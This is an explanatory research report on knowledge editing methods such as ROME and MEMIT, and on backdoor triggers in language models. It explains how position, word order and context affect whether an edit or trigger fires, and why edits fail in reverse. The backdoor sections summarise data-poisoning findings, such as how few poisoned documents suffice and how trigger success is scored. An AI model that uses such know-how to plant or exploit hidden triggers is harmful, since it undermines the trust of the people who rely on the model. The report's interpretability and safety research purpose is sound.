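# Position and context dependence of knowledge edits and backdoor triggers in language models

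## What are knowledge edits and backdoor triggers?

A knowledge edit is a change to a language model meant to replace one stored fact and leave the rest alone. A backdoor trigger is an input pattern, often a short phrase, that sets off a hidden behaviour the model learned in training. Either can work in one prompt and fail in another that has the same key words in a different place, in a different order or among different sentences.

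If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". But it still completes "The most famous tower in Paris is the" with "Eiffel Tower", as it would have before the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known editing methods, and described its edits as directional. According to the paper, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated in reverse, so changing both takes two edits.

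### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

The models in this report are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

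Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention moves information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as reading from the vector of one token and writing to the vector of another. The MLP works on each token separately and applies the same transformation at every position. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says that attention mostly routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

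Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to the token's vector, so a later layer receives a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. For the token at position $i$, after $L$ layers,

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is what attention adds in layer $\ell$, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is what the MLP adds. The sum helps to explain why editing is possible at all. A change to one MLP's output at one token puts a new term into the sum, and every later layer can use it.

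In these models, a rule called the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the vector at "Tower" depends on "The Eiffel Tower" and any text before it, but not on the words that follow. Only the vector at "of" can draw on the whole prompt. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, therefore treat the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that needs the full input.

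Text before a subject (its prefix context) can alter how the model represents the subject, but text after it cannot. Later text can still affect the answer by changing what information the final token takes from earlier tokens.

### How a model represents position

Without a mask or an added position signal, attention doesn't account for the order of its input tokens. One way to supply the order, used in GPT-2 and GPT-3, is to learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's starting vector (*Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens*, 2025). "Eiffel" therefore enters the first layer as a different vector when it is the first token than when it is the fortieth.

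The Llama models use rotary position embedding instead. It rotates the vectors that attention compares, each by an angle proportional to its token's position. When attention compares a token at position $i$ with one at position $j$, the two rotations partly cancel and only the difference $i-j$ remains. In the notation of Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, the score is

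$$Z_{ij} = x_i W_Q \, R_{i-j} \, W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. Moving both tokens ten places to the right leaves the rotation as it was.

Absolute position has an influence even in a rotary model, and *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces this influence to the causal mask and the residual stream. Under the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth divides its attention among ten tokens, so the number of available tokens indicates the position. The residual stream carries positional information into later layers. To separate the two sources, the study removes the mask without retraining the model and attributes any positional information that remains to the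 residual stream. The split is approximate because removing the mask also changes the model's activations.

The mask also gives early tokens extra weight, because they influence later tokens both directly and through every token in between. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network of attention layers with no position encoding, the first token's share of every later token's context approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Real models have MLPs and a finite number of layers, so the theorem describes only a tendency in them. Rotary encoding counters this tendency within each layer by favoring nearby tokens. Even so, the start of a prompt is an unusual position, and a test that always puts the key words there may measure the effect of that position.

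### Facts and the ways to edit them

Researchers who study knowledge editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model should supply the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the old object, Paris, with a new object, Rome. This format is convenient, but it represents the fact in only one direction, from subject to object. Someone who learns that the tower has moved to Rome also learns that Rome now has the tower and Paris no longer does, but the triple doesn't include these facts about the two cities.

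There are three main ways to make the swap.

**Locate-then-edit** methods first identify the layers that seem to hold the fact, then use a formula to compute a change to their weights. ROME edits a single MLP layer, using a vector it reads at the last token of the subject's name. Its follow-up, MEMIT, makes many edits at once. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) counts locate-then-edit among the mainstream approaches and attributes this to its simplicity and strong results.

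**Fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the new fact. The editor chooses which weights may change and adjusts them step by step until the model assigns the new object a high probability. No formula determines the result in advance, so much depends on the training objective. *KLOD* (2026), a fine-tuning method, focuses on an objective that preserves the model's other predictions, rather than on where a fact is stored.

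**In-context editing** states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The simplest version puts a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before the question. More elaborate versions add worked examples. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual types: examples that restate the new fact, ask for it in other words, or give a neighbouring fact that should not change. The edit lasts only while its text stays in the prompt.

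*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) also lists methods that train a second network to predict the weight change and methods that attach a separate memory to the model. All the weight-changing methods have side effects. In experiments reported in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), models' general abilities deteriorated as edits accumulated, largely regardless of the editing algorithm.

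### How researchers score an edit

Three scores are standard for evaluating knowledge edits. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new object on the prompt used for editing. Paraphrase success, which many papers call generalization, is the same share measured on reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about other subjects on which the model still gives the right answer.

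Much depends on what counts as giving an answer. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, each with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old object is true. An edit passes the efficacy test there if the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one:

$$P(\text{new object}) > P(\text{old object}).$$

The new object need not be the model's top answer, although the same researchers did require this on a second benchmark, zsRE. *HiEdit* (2026) still computes efficacy on CounterFact by the comparison rule, so a score near 100% may show only that the model assigns Rome a higher probability than Paris.

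Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one fact at a time, and tested it on 7,500 CounterFact records:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The unedited model (first row) already preferred the false object about a fifth of the time and got only 78.1% of the neighbouring facts right, so ROME's 75.4% is a small loss. Edits made by plain fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but damaged the neighbouring facts. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the weights spared most of the neighbouring facts, but the edits then carried over to only about half of the paraphrases.

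An edit can have 100% efficacy and still fail on the prompt about the most famous tower in Paris. Every efficacy and paraphrase prompt gives the subject and tests whether the model produces the object. None tests whether the model can name the tower when given a city, so an edit can score near-perfectly on both measures and still work in only one direction.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

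A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a specific pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. Researchers first studied backdoors in image models and later in text models. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made the subject prominent in AI safety by showing that deliberately trained hidden behaviours can survive standard safety training.

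The triggered behaviour need not be harmful, and harmless behaviour is better for studying the mechanism. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French models, trained it to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 99% for such triggers in these models. A program can identify the output language, so scoring needs little judgement.

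*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used a similar switch, from English to German, and measured it in three ways. Attack success rate is the share of outputs that switch language when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy is the share that stay in English when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that stay in English when the prompt contains a phrase similar to the trigger.

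The last two measure false activation, which is when the hidden behaviour appears without the full trigger. If 3 outputs in 100 switch to German after a lookalike phrase, near-trigger accuracy is 97% and false activation on lookalikes is 3%. Measuring them separately is useful because a model that never switches on clean text may still respond to half of its trigger.

An attack success rate is also measured on prompts built in a particular way. In the Gaperon experiments, the researchers appended the Latin phrase to the end of an English passage, so their 99% success rate is little evidence of how well the same phrase works at the start or in the middle.

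### What edits and triggers have in common

With both knowledge edits and backdoor triggers, a behaviour depends on the model recognising something in its input. The model's later layers operate on vectors, and the vector for a word depends on the word's position and the text before it. The same string can therefore produce different internal patterns in two prompts, and an edit or trigger that works in one may have no effect in the other.

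The two differ in how they enter the model. A locate-then-edit method usually computes a single weight change by formula, so the editor knows which layer changed and which token the edit relies on. A backdoor usually comes from training on many examples. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents were enough in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That is a tiny part of the training data, but far more than one statement of a fact. Training determines which features of the trigger matter, and researchers have to discover them afterwards. Edits made by fine-tuning are more like backdoors in this respect, since they also come from gradual training.

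Edits and triggers also have different aims. An edit should hold under any wording that concerns the fact, while a trigger should work only for one phrase and not for similar ones. Specificity and near-trigger accuracy therefore measure much the same thing, which is whether the change affects only the inputs it should. None of Souly and colleagues' three measures corresponds to paraphrase success, so high scores on all three don't show how well a trigger works when its position or the surrounding text changes.

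### Position, order and surrounding text

"Context dependence" can refer to several different things, and experiments often change more than one of them together.

Absolute position is the number of tokens before the key words in the prompt. For example, "The Eiffel Tower" may open the prompt or begin at token 200.

Relative order is the order in which the key words appear relative to each other. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the subject comes before the relation, and in "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is", it comes after. The words of a multi-word trigger can also appear in order or rearranged.

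Surrounding text is everything else in the prompt. For example, the question about the tower can follow "I spent last week in Berlin", which names a city other than the answer, or "I spent last week in bed", which names no city.

Word order is fairly easy to vary alone. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words of the Gaperon trigger and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. The trigger worked in 98.9% of cases in its original order, in about 96% under four of the rearrangements, and in 69.8% when they reversed the words completely. However, the rearrangements also moved each word by a few tokens. An experimenter can also vary the surrounding text by replacing one prefix with another of the same length in tokens.

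Absolute position is hard to test separately from context, because moving a phrase further into the prompt requires putting other text before it, and the causal mask lets that text affect how the model processes the phrase. If success drops after 200 tokens of filler, the cause might be the distance or the filler's content. Comparing several fillers of equal length can help tell which.

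## How does the model find an edited fact, and why does word order matter?

A locate-then-edit method writes a new fact at a specific place in the network, and that location determines which prompts will elicit the fact. ROME edits a middle MLP layer at the last token of the subject's name, a location chosen after an experiment called causal tracing.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing obscures the subject of a prompt, then tests which single part of the original computation is enough to restore the model's answer. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL in three ways on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

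1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

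They repeat the third run for each token and layer in turn. The score for each restored vector is its indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Nobody had predicted this effect, whereas the strong effect at the last token of the prompt in the top layers was expected, because the model produces its answer from that position.

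The researchers then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs regained only 1.6. They also restored a vector while keeping the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. An early vector at the subject therefore helps mainly because of what the MLPs in the middle layers add to it.

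From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a vector identifying the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies those properties to the last token. They then tried ROME edits at many combinations of token and layer. The edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over best to paraphrases around layer 18, which fits the proposal.

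### Attention knockout and the three steps of recall

Causal tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how information travels from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed that route in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, partly because other researchers had changed facts by editing layers that causal tracing had not identified. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so they blocked parts of it using a method called attention knockout. They set the last token's attention scores for chosen earlier tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

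They blocked a window of neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), on about 1,200 prompts per model that the model already answered correctly. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

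Nearly all the useful information in the subject's name comes from its final token. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived when researchers blocked every subject token except the last, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when they blocked the last token and left another open. This blocking method, called knockout, can miss some information, because it may have moved between tokens in layers below the blocked window. A drop in probability is therefore good evidence that a link matters, while the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the link carries nothing.

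To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues converted it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject. Cancelling the output of the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

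One of these attributes must then be selected at the last token. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at that token. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector at that point, so attention did more than copy the strongest attribute.

Geva and colleagues summarise recall in three steps. Early layers gather many of the subject's attributes in the vector at its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model uses it to extract one attribute from the subject's vector.

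Later work found that the selection step is messier than this. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and described recall as a sum of separate contributions. Some attention heads extract facts about the subject regardless of the relation in the prompt, so one of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do some of both, and the MLPs at the last token also promote answers of the right type. The correct answer ranks first because several of these contributions add to its score. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked "France" first, followed by "Belgium", another country, and "Paris", another fact about the tower.

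If recall works this way, a new object written into the subject's vector may surface even when the prompt asks about something else.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $Wk$. To insert a fact, it computes a key $k_*$ that represents the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new object, then changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

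The key comes from running the model on short texts that end with the subject. ROME has the model generate 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, places each before the subject, and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the last subject token:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s),$$

where $x_j$ is a prefix and $s$ is the subject. The averaging is there because the vector at the subject varies with the words before it.

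ROME finds the value by optimising a vector $v_*$ so that, when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token, the model predicts the new object after the editing prompt. Random prefixes precede the prompt here too. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. The model's weights stay fixed during optimisation.

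The last step changes the weights by formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the layer's keys, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text. It measures how strongly ordinary keys use each direction. The formula ensures that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ while fitting the existing key-value pairs as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a rank-one matrix, so the method is called "rank-one model editing".

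The relation affects $v_*$ but not the key $k_*$, because ROME computes the key from texts that end at the subject, before any relation appears.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the vector $z$ that the last subject token should have after layer 8 if the model is to give the new object. It then works upwards from layer 3, asking each MLP to supply part of the gap between $z$ and the current vector $h^{L}$:

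$$r^{\ell} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - \ell + 1},$$

where $L$ is the top edited layer, here 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 whatever is left, so all six contribute about equally. MEMIT reruns the model after each change, because altering one layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

Within a layer, MEMIT stores a whole batch of edits with one formula:

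$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, the columns of $R$ are the output changes those keys should produce, and $C_0$ is the covariance of existing keys multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update preserves old associations. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J on the zsRE benchmark, MEMIT had an efficacy of 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one edit at a time.

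### How much of an edit a prompt retrieves

A real prompt rarely produces exactly the averaged key $k_*$. Suppose that it produces some other key $k$ at the last subject token. ROME's formula gives the exact change in the edited layer's output:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the edit's full effect. The number in front of it is the retrieved fraction:

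$$f(k) = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 when $k = k_*$, and the edit applies in full. It is 0 when $k$ has nothing in common with $k_*$ by this measure, and the layer then behaves as it did before the edit. The fraction can also exceed 1 or be negative.

Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0.6, 0.8)$. The numerator is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6$ and the denominator is 1, so the edit applies at 0.6 of its full strength for this prompt. Both keys have length 1, so the reduction comes entirely from the change in direction.

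With a realistic $C$, a query key that shares a rare feature with the edited key retrieves more of the edit than one that shares a common feature. Suppose that keys vary more along the first coordinate than the second, so that $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, and let $k_* = (1, 1)$. A query key $(1, 0)$, which shares only the common feature, retrieves $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ of the edit, while $(0, 1)$, which shares only the rarer one, retrieves $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, each would retrieve half. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ discounts features that most keys have, which helps keep the edit from affecting unrelated subjects.

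In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the numerator the whitened similarity of the two keys. In their measurements, they divide it by a subject's similarity to itself, which gives the same kind of ratio.

For a single MEMIT edit, the same ratio applies within each edited layer. But the six layers have different keys and covariance matrices, so a prompt may match the edit well in one layer and poorly in another. If MEMIT has stored a batch of edits, a query key can also retrieve part of any other edit whose key it resembles.

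### Why part of an edit may not be enough

Yan and colleagues describe the editing mechanism as additive, meaning that the model keeps its earlier associations and the new value has to outweigh them. But the final answer is all or nothing, because only one word can be the most probable.

Suppose that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) before the edit, and that the full edit moves the difference by 8 logits towards "Rome". On the editing prompt, "Rome" then leads by 3. On a prompt that retrieves 60% of the edit, the shift is 4.8, so "Paris" still leads by 0.2. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Rome" would have risen from about 0.7% to 45%, but a test would still record a failure.

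More generally, if the old object leads by $g$ before the edit and the full edit shifts the difference by $S$, the new object wins when

$$f(k) > \frac{g}{S}.$$

In the example the threshold is $5/8 = 0.625$, so the model would output different cities for two prompts with retrieved fractions of 0.60 and 0.65. This is why a small change to a prompt can seem to switch an edit off.

The calculation assumes that later layers pass the change on in proportion to its size. Yan and colleagues make a similar simplification by treating the edited layer as if it reached the output through a single attention layer. Real models have many layers in between, so the threshold is only a guide to the behaviour and can't predict a particular answer. An editor could lower the threshold by writing a larger value, but this would also increase the effect on every unrelated key that partly matches.

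### What the causal mask does to the key

Because of the causal mask, a relation placed after the subject can't affect the key. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" therefore retrieve the same fraction of the edit, even though only the first is about location. Whether the model then outputs "Rome" depends on what it selects at the last token.

Models often apply an edit to relations it was not meant to change. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models after MEMIT edits. The models favoured the new object over the correct answer in 70% to 75% of prompts that combined the edited subject with a different relation, but produced the new object in only 18% to 21% of prompts that combined the edited relation with a different subject. Ye and colleagues point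 out that MEMIT's objective fits "change this relation for this subject" and "give the new object whenever this subject appears" equally well.

This is expected from a key that contains the subject but no relation. The usual specificity score doesn't detect the problem because it tests only prompts about other subjects.

The prompt "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is" puts the relation before the subject. The vector at "Tower" can then include information from "city" and "home", so the key may differ from the one that ROME stored. Averaging the key over random prefixes gives some protection, but those prefixes are short stretches of generated text, not questions about the tower's location. If the retrieved fraction falls below the threshold, the model answers "Paris", even though the prompt names the same subject and asks for the same fact.

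A prompt that gives only the object, as in a test of reverse recall, has no subject token at which the model can form the key.

### Experiments on subject and relation order

Researchers have compared the two orders in ordinary, unedited models. Their results bear on the selection step more than on the key.

Geva and colleagues split their prompts into those that begin with the subject and those that mention it later. Subject information reached the last token in the same range of layers in both groups. But blocking the relation did more damage, and across more layers, when the relation came first.

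They attribute this difference to the first position in the prompt. Blocking attention to the first token typically lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whatever the token was. In a relation-first prompt the first token belongs to the relation, so an experiment that blocks the relation also blocks the first position. When they repeated the main experiment and left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The relation still reached the last token before the subject did, but much of the apparent importance of the relation in those layers had come from its position. (The first position can also change the key itself, sometimes badly enough for an edit to wreck the model.)

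A different method gives a less clear-cut result. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) used causal tracing, adding noise to either the subject or the relation and then restoring the vector of the prompt's last token at different layers. Their main template puts the subject first, as in "Given France, the capital of this one is". In Mistral-7B, restoring the vector had no effect in layers 0 to 3. In layers 4 to 15 it helped only when the noise was on the relation, and from layer 16 it helped in both cases. A Llama model had the same three stages at slightly different depths.

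To test the middle stage, they copied the last token's vectors from one prompt into another, from the first layer up to a chosen stopping point. For example, the first prompt might ask for the capital of France and the second for the currency of Germany. The second prompt should now produce "Berlin" if the copied vectors carry only the relation, and "Paris" if they carry the subject too. For countries and capitals, the equivalent of "Berlin" appeared in 88.3% of cases when copying stopped in layers 9 to 17, and the equivalent of "Paris" in 94.1% when copying continued into layers 18 to 32.

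Wang and colleagues then tried two templates that put the relation first, including "Tell me that the capital of France is". The relation's effect still appeared before the subject's, but the gap was much smaller, and the three stages were no longer distinct. They suspect a position bias like the one Geva and colleagues found, but didn't test for it. The new templates also changed the wording and the distance between the subject and the end of the prompt, so order may not be the only cause.

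The stages can still be distinct when the relation comes first. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, swapped the last token's vector between prompts such as "The capital of France is" and measured the layer at which the swap began to change the answer. Using a donor prompt about the language of France should change the answer to "French" once the vector carries the relation, and using one about the capital of Japan should change it to "Tokyo" once the vector carries the subject. Agarwal counted the relation or subject as in control from the first tested layer where its swap succeeded more than 40% of the time and did so again at the next tested layer.

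| Model | Layers in model | Relation in control from | Subject in control from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The gap depends on the cut-off. At 50%, it was only 4 to 10 layers, but the relation came first in every model at every cut-off from 20% to 50%.

Agarwal also swapped vectors at the subject's own token. In early layers this changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while swapping the last token's vector did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed. The subject's identity is thus available at its own token from the start, but it determines the answer only after attention has moved it to the end of the prompt. An edit in the middle layers could therefore change the subject's vector before attention copies its information to the last token,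 although Agarwal didn't test edits.

For questions about word forms, the evidence is mixed on whether the subject or the relation takes effect first. When Wang and colleagues asked for the past tense or the comparative of a word, the subject's effect was strong from the first layer and the relation's rose gradually, the opposite of the pattern for facts. They suggest that the model can apply a grammatical rule without working out a word's meaning over many layers. Agarwal's eight kinds of prompt included past tenses, plurals and comparatives, yet the relation came first overall. The two results may be compatible, because Agarwal's curves average several kinds of prompt and might not show that one of them has the opposite order. The methods also differ, since one restores a vector after adding noise to the prompt and the other replaces it with a vector from a different prompt.

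## Does an edit work when the question names the object instead of the subject?

Usually it doesn't. Informal tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J in 2022 compared prompts that named the edited subject with prompts that left it out. After a ROME edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote as if the tower stood in Rome whenever the prompt contained "Eiffel Tower". But it wrote about the Colosseum when the prompt started from Rome, and still wrote about the Eiffel Tower when the prompt was about Paris. Many other edits also failed to show up when the prompt named the object instead of the subject.

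The Colosseum really is in Rome, so that answer proves little. The Paris prompt is better evidence, because if the edit had fully worked, the model would no longer place the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

Describing the subject instead of naming it also tended to make the edit fail. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model answered English when the prompt contained her name, but French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Another edit made the model answer "French" in every tested prompt containing "Jeff Bezos", but prompts with "founder of Amazon" gave mixed results. These were a few hand-picked prompts, so they don't show how common the failure is.

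### How the BAKE benchmark reverses a fact

The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that need "B is A". In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, an updated version of a 2023 preprint, Xu, Ma and colleagues measured how common this failure is after an edit, using their benchmark BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing).

Each test case starts from two true facts with the same relation, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "London is the capital of England". The edit makes Paris the capital of England. The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and the model should answer "Paris" instead of "London". Xu and colleagues keep a case only if the unedited model prefers "London", so accuracy on these questions is zero before any edit.

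An open question like this needs a relation with only one right answer in reverse, such as "Apple developed the iPhone", since the iPhone has one developer. It doesn't work for "*The Trial* was written by Kafka", because Kafka also wrote *The Castle*, or for the Eiffel Tower edit, because many things are in Rome. For relations with several right answers, BAKE uses only a yes/no question, which names both the subject and the object.

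One part of the benchmark has 4,694 edits over 25 relations that allow open reverse questions, which it also asks in yes/no form. The other has 3,184 edits over 20 relations that allow only yes/no questions.

The open questions are demanding because the edit changes a fact about Paris but leaves the model's separate fact about London unchanged. To answer correctly, the model must gain a link from England to Paris that is stronger than its existing link from England to London. A score of zero could therefore mean that the edit had no effect in reverse, or that its effect was too weak to displace "London" as the answer.

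### Near-perfect forwards, near zero backwards

These are the results for Llama-3 8B on the relations that allow open questions:

| Method | Efficacy | Open reverse question | Yes/no reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| MEMIT | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| WISE | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
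| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

Xu and colleagues tested editing methods on six models, and only IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt, scored above 9% on open reverse questions in any of them. IKE scored between 36% and 54%. AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method, confines its weight changes to directions with little effect on existing knowledge. This protects other facts but does almost nothing for the reverse question. WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, also scored no higher than 9%.

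On Llama-3 8B, most of the weight-changing methods left the probability of the desired reverse answer unchanged or lowered it, and the probability of the original answer hardly changed. When asked "What is the capital of England?", the edited model behaves much as it did before.

IKE does better because it puts the new fact in the prompt, where the model can attend to both names whichever one the question uses. It still fails about half the time. In most of its errors in the first 1,000 cases, the model gave the original answer. For example, after an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love", the model still named Ed Cobb when asked who wrote the song. Adding in-context examples to models edited with ROME or MEMIT also raised their reverse scores, though not to IKE's level.

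The yes/no scores are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues treat the score before editing as zero, but Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the filter checks only the open question. A model that answers "London" to the open question may still say yes when asked whether the capital of England is Paris. The two unedited models that Guo and colleagues measured did this on 30.6% and 18.2% of the yes/no questions. The models in the table are different, but AlphaEdit's 30.24% could include many answers that the model would have given without the edit.

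A yes/no question such as "Is Paris the capital of England?" names the subject, Paris, as well as the object, so the model can use the edited fact in its original direction. A correct "yes" therefore doesn't show that the model can produce "Paris" when the question names only England.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for unedited models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and the gap disappeared in multiple-choice questions. The paper concludes that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. The same objection applies here, because a multiple-choice question lists the possible subjects and a model could check each one using only its forward link. The nine-point gap is also small next to the gap for edits. Pretraining text often states a fact in both directions, while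 an edit usually states it in one.

### Why the model never reads the edit

The retrieved fraction explains the near-zero scores. "What is the capital of England?" doesn't mention Paris, so none of its tokens should produce a key very similar to the one ROME stored for "Paris", and the edit has almost no effect at any of them. At "England", the model retrieves the properties it already associated with England, including London.

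Even if the key at "England" matched the edited key perfectly, the edit wouldn't help the model answer the reverse question. ROME optimizes the value $v_*$ to make the model output "England" after a prompt about Paris. Retrieving that value in the reverse question would promote "England" when the right answer is "Paris", so the reverse fact needs its own key and value.

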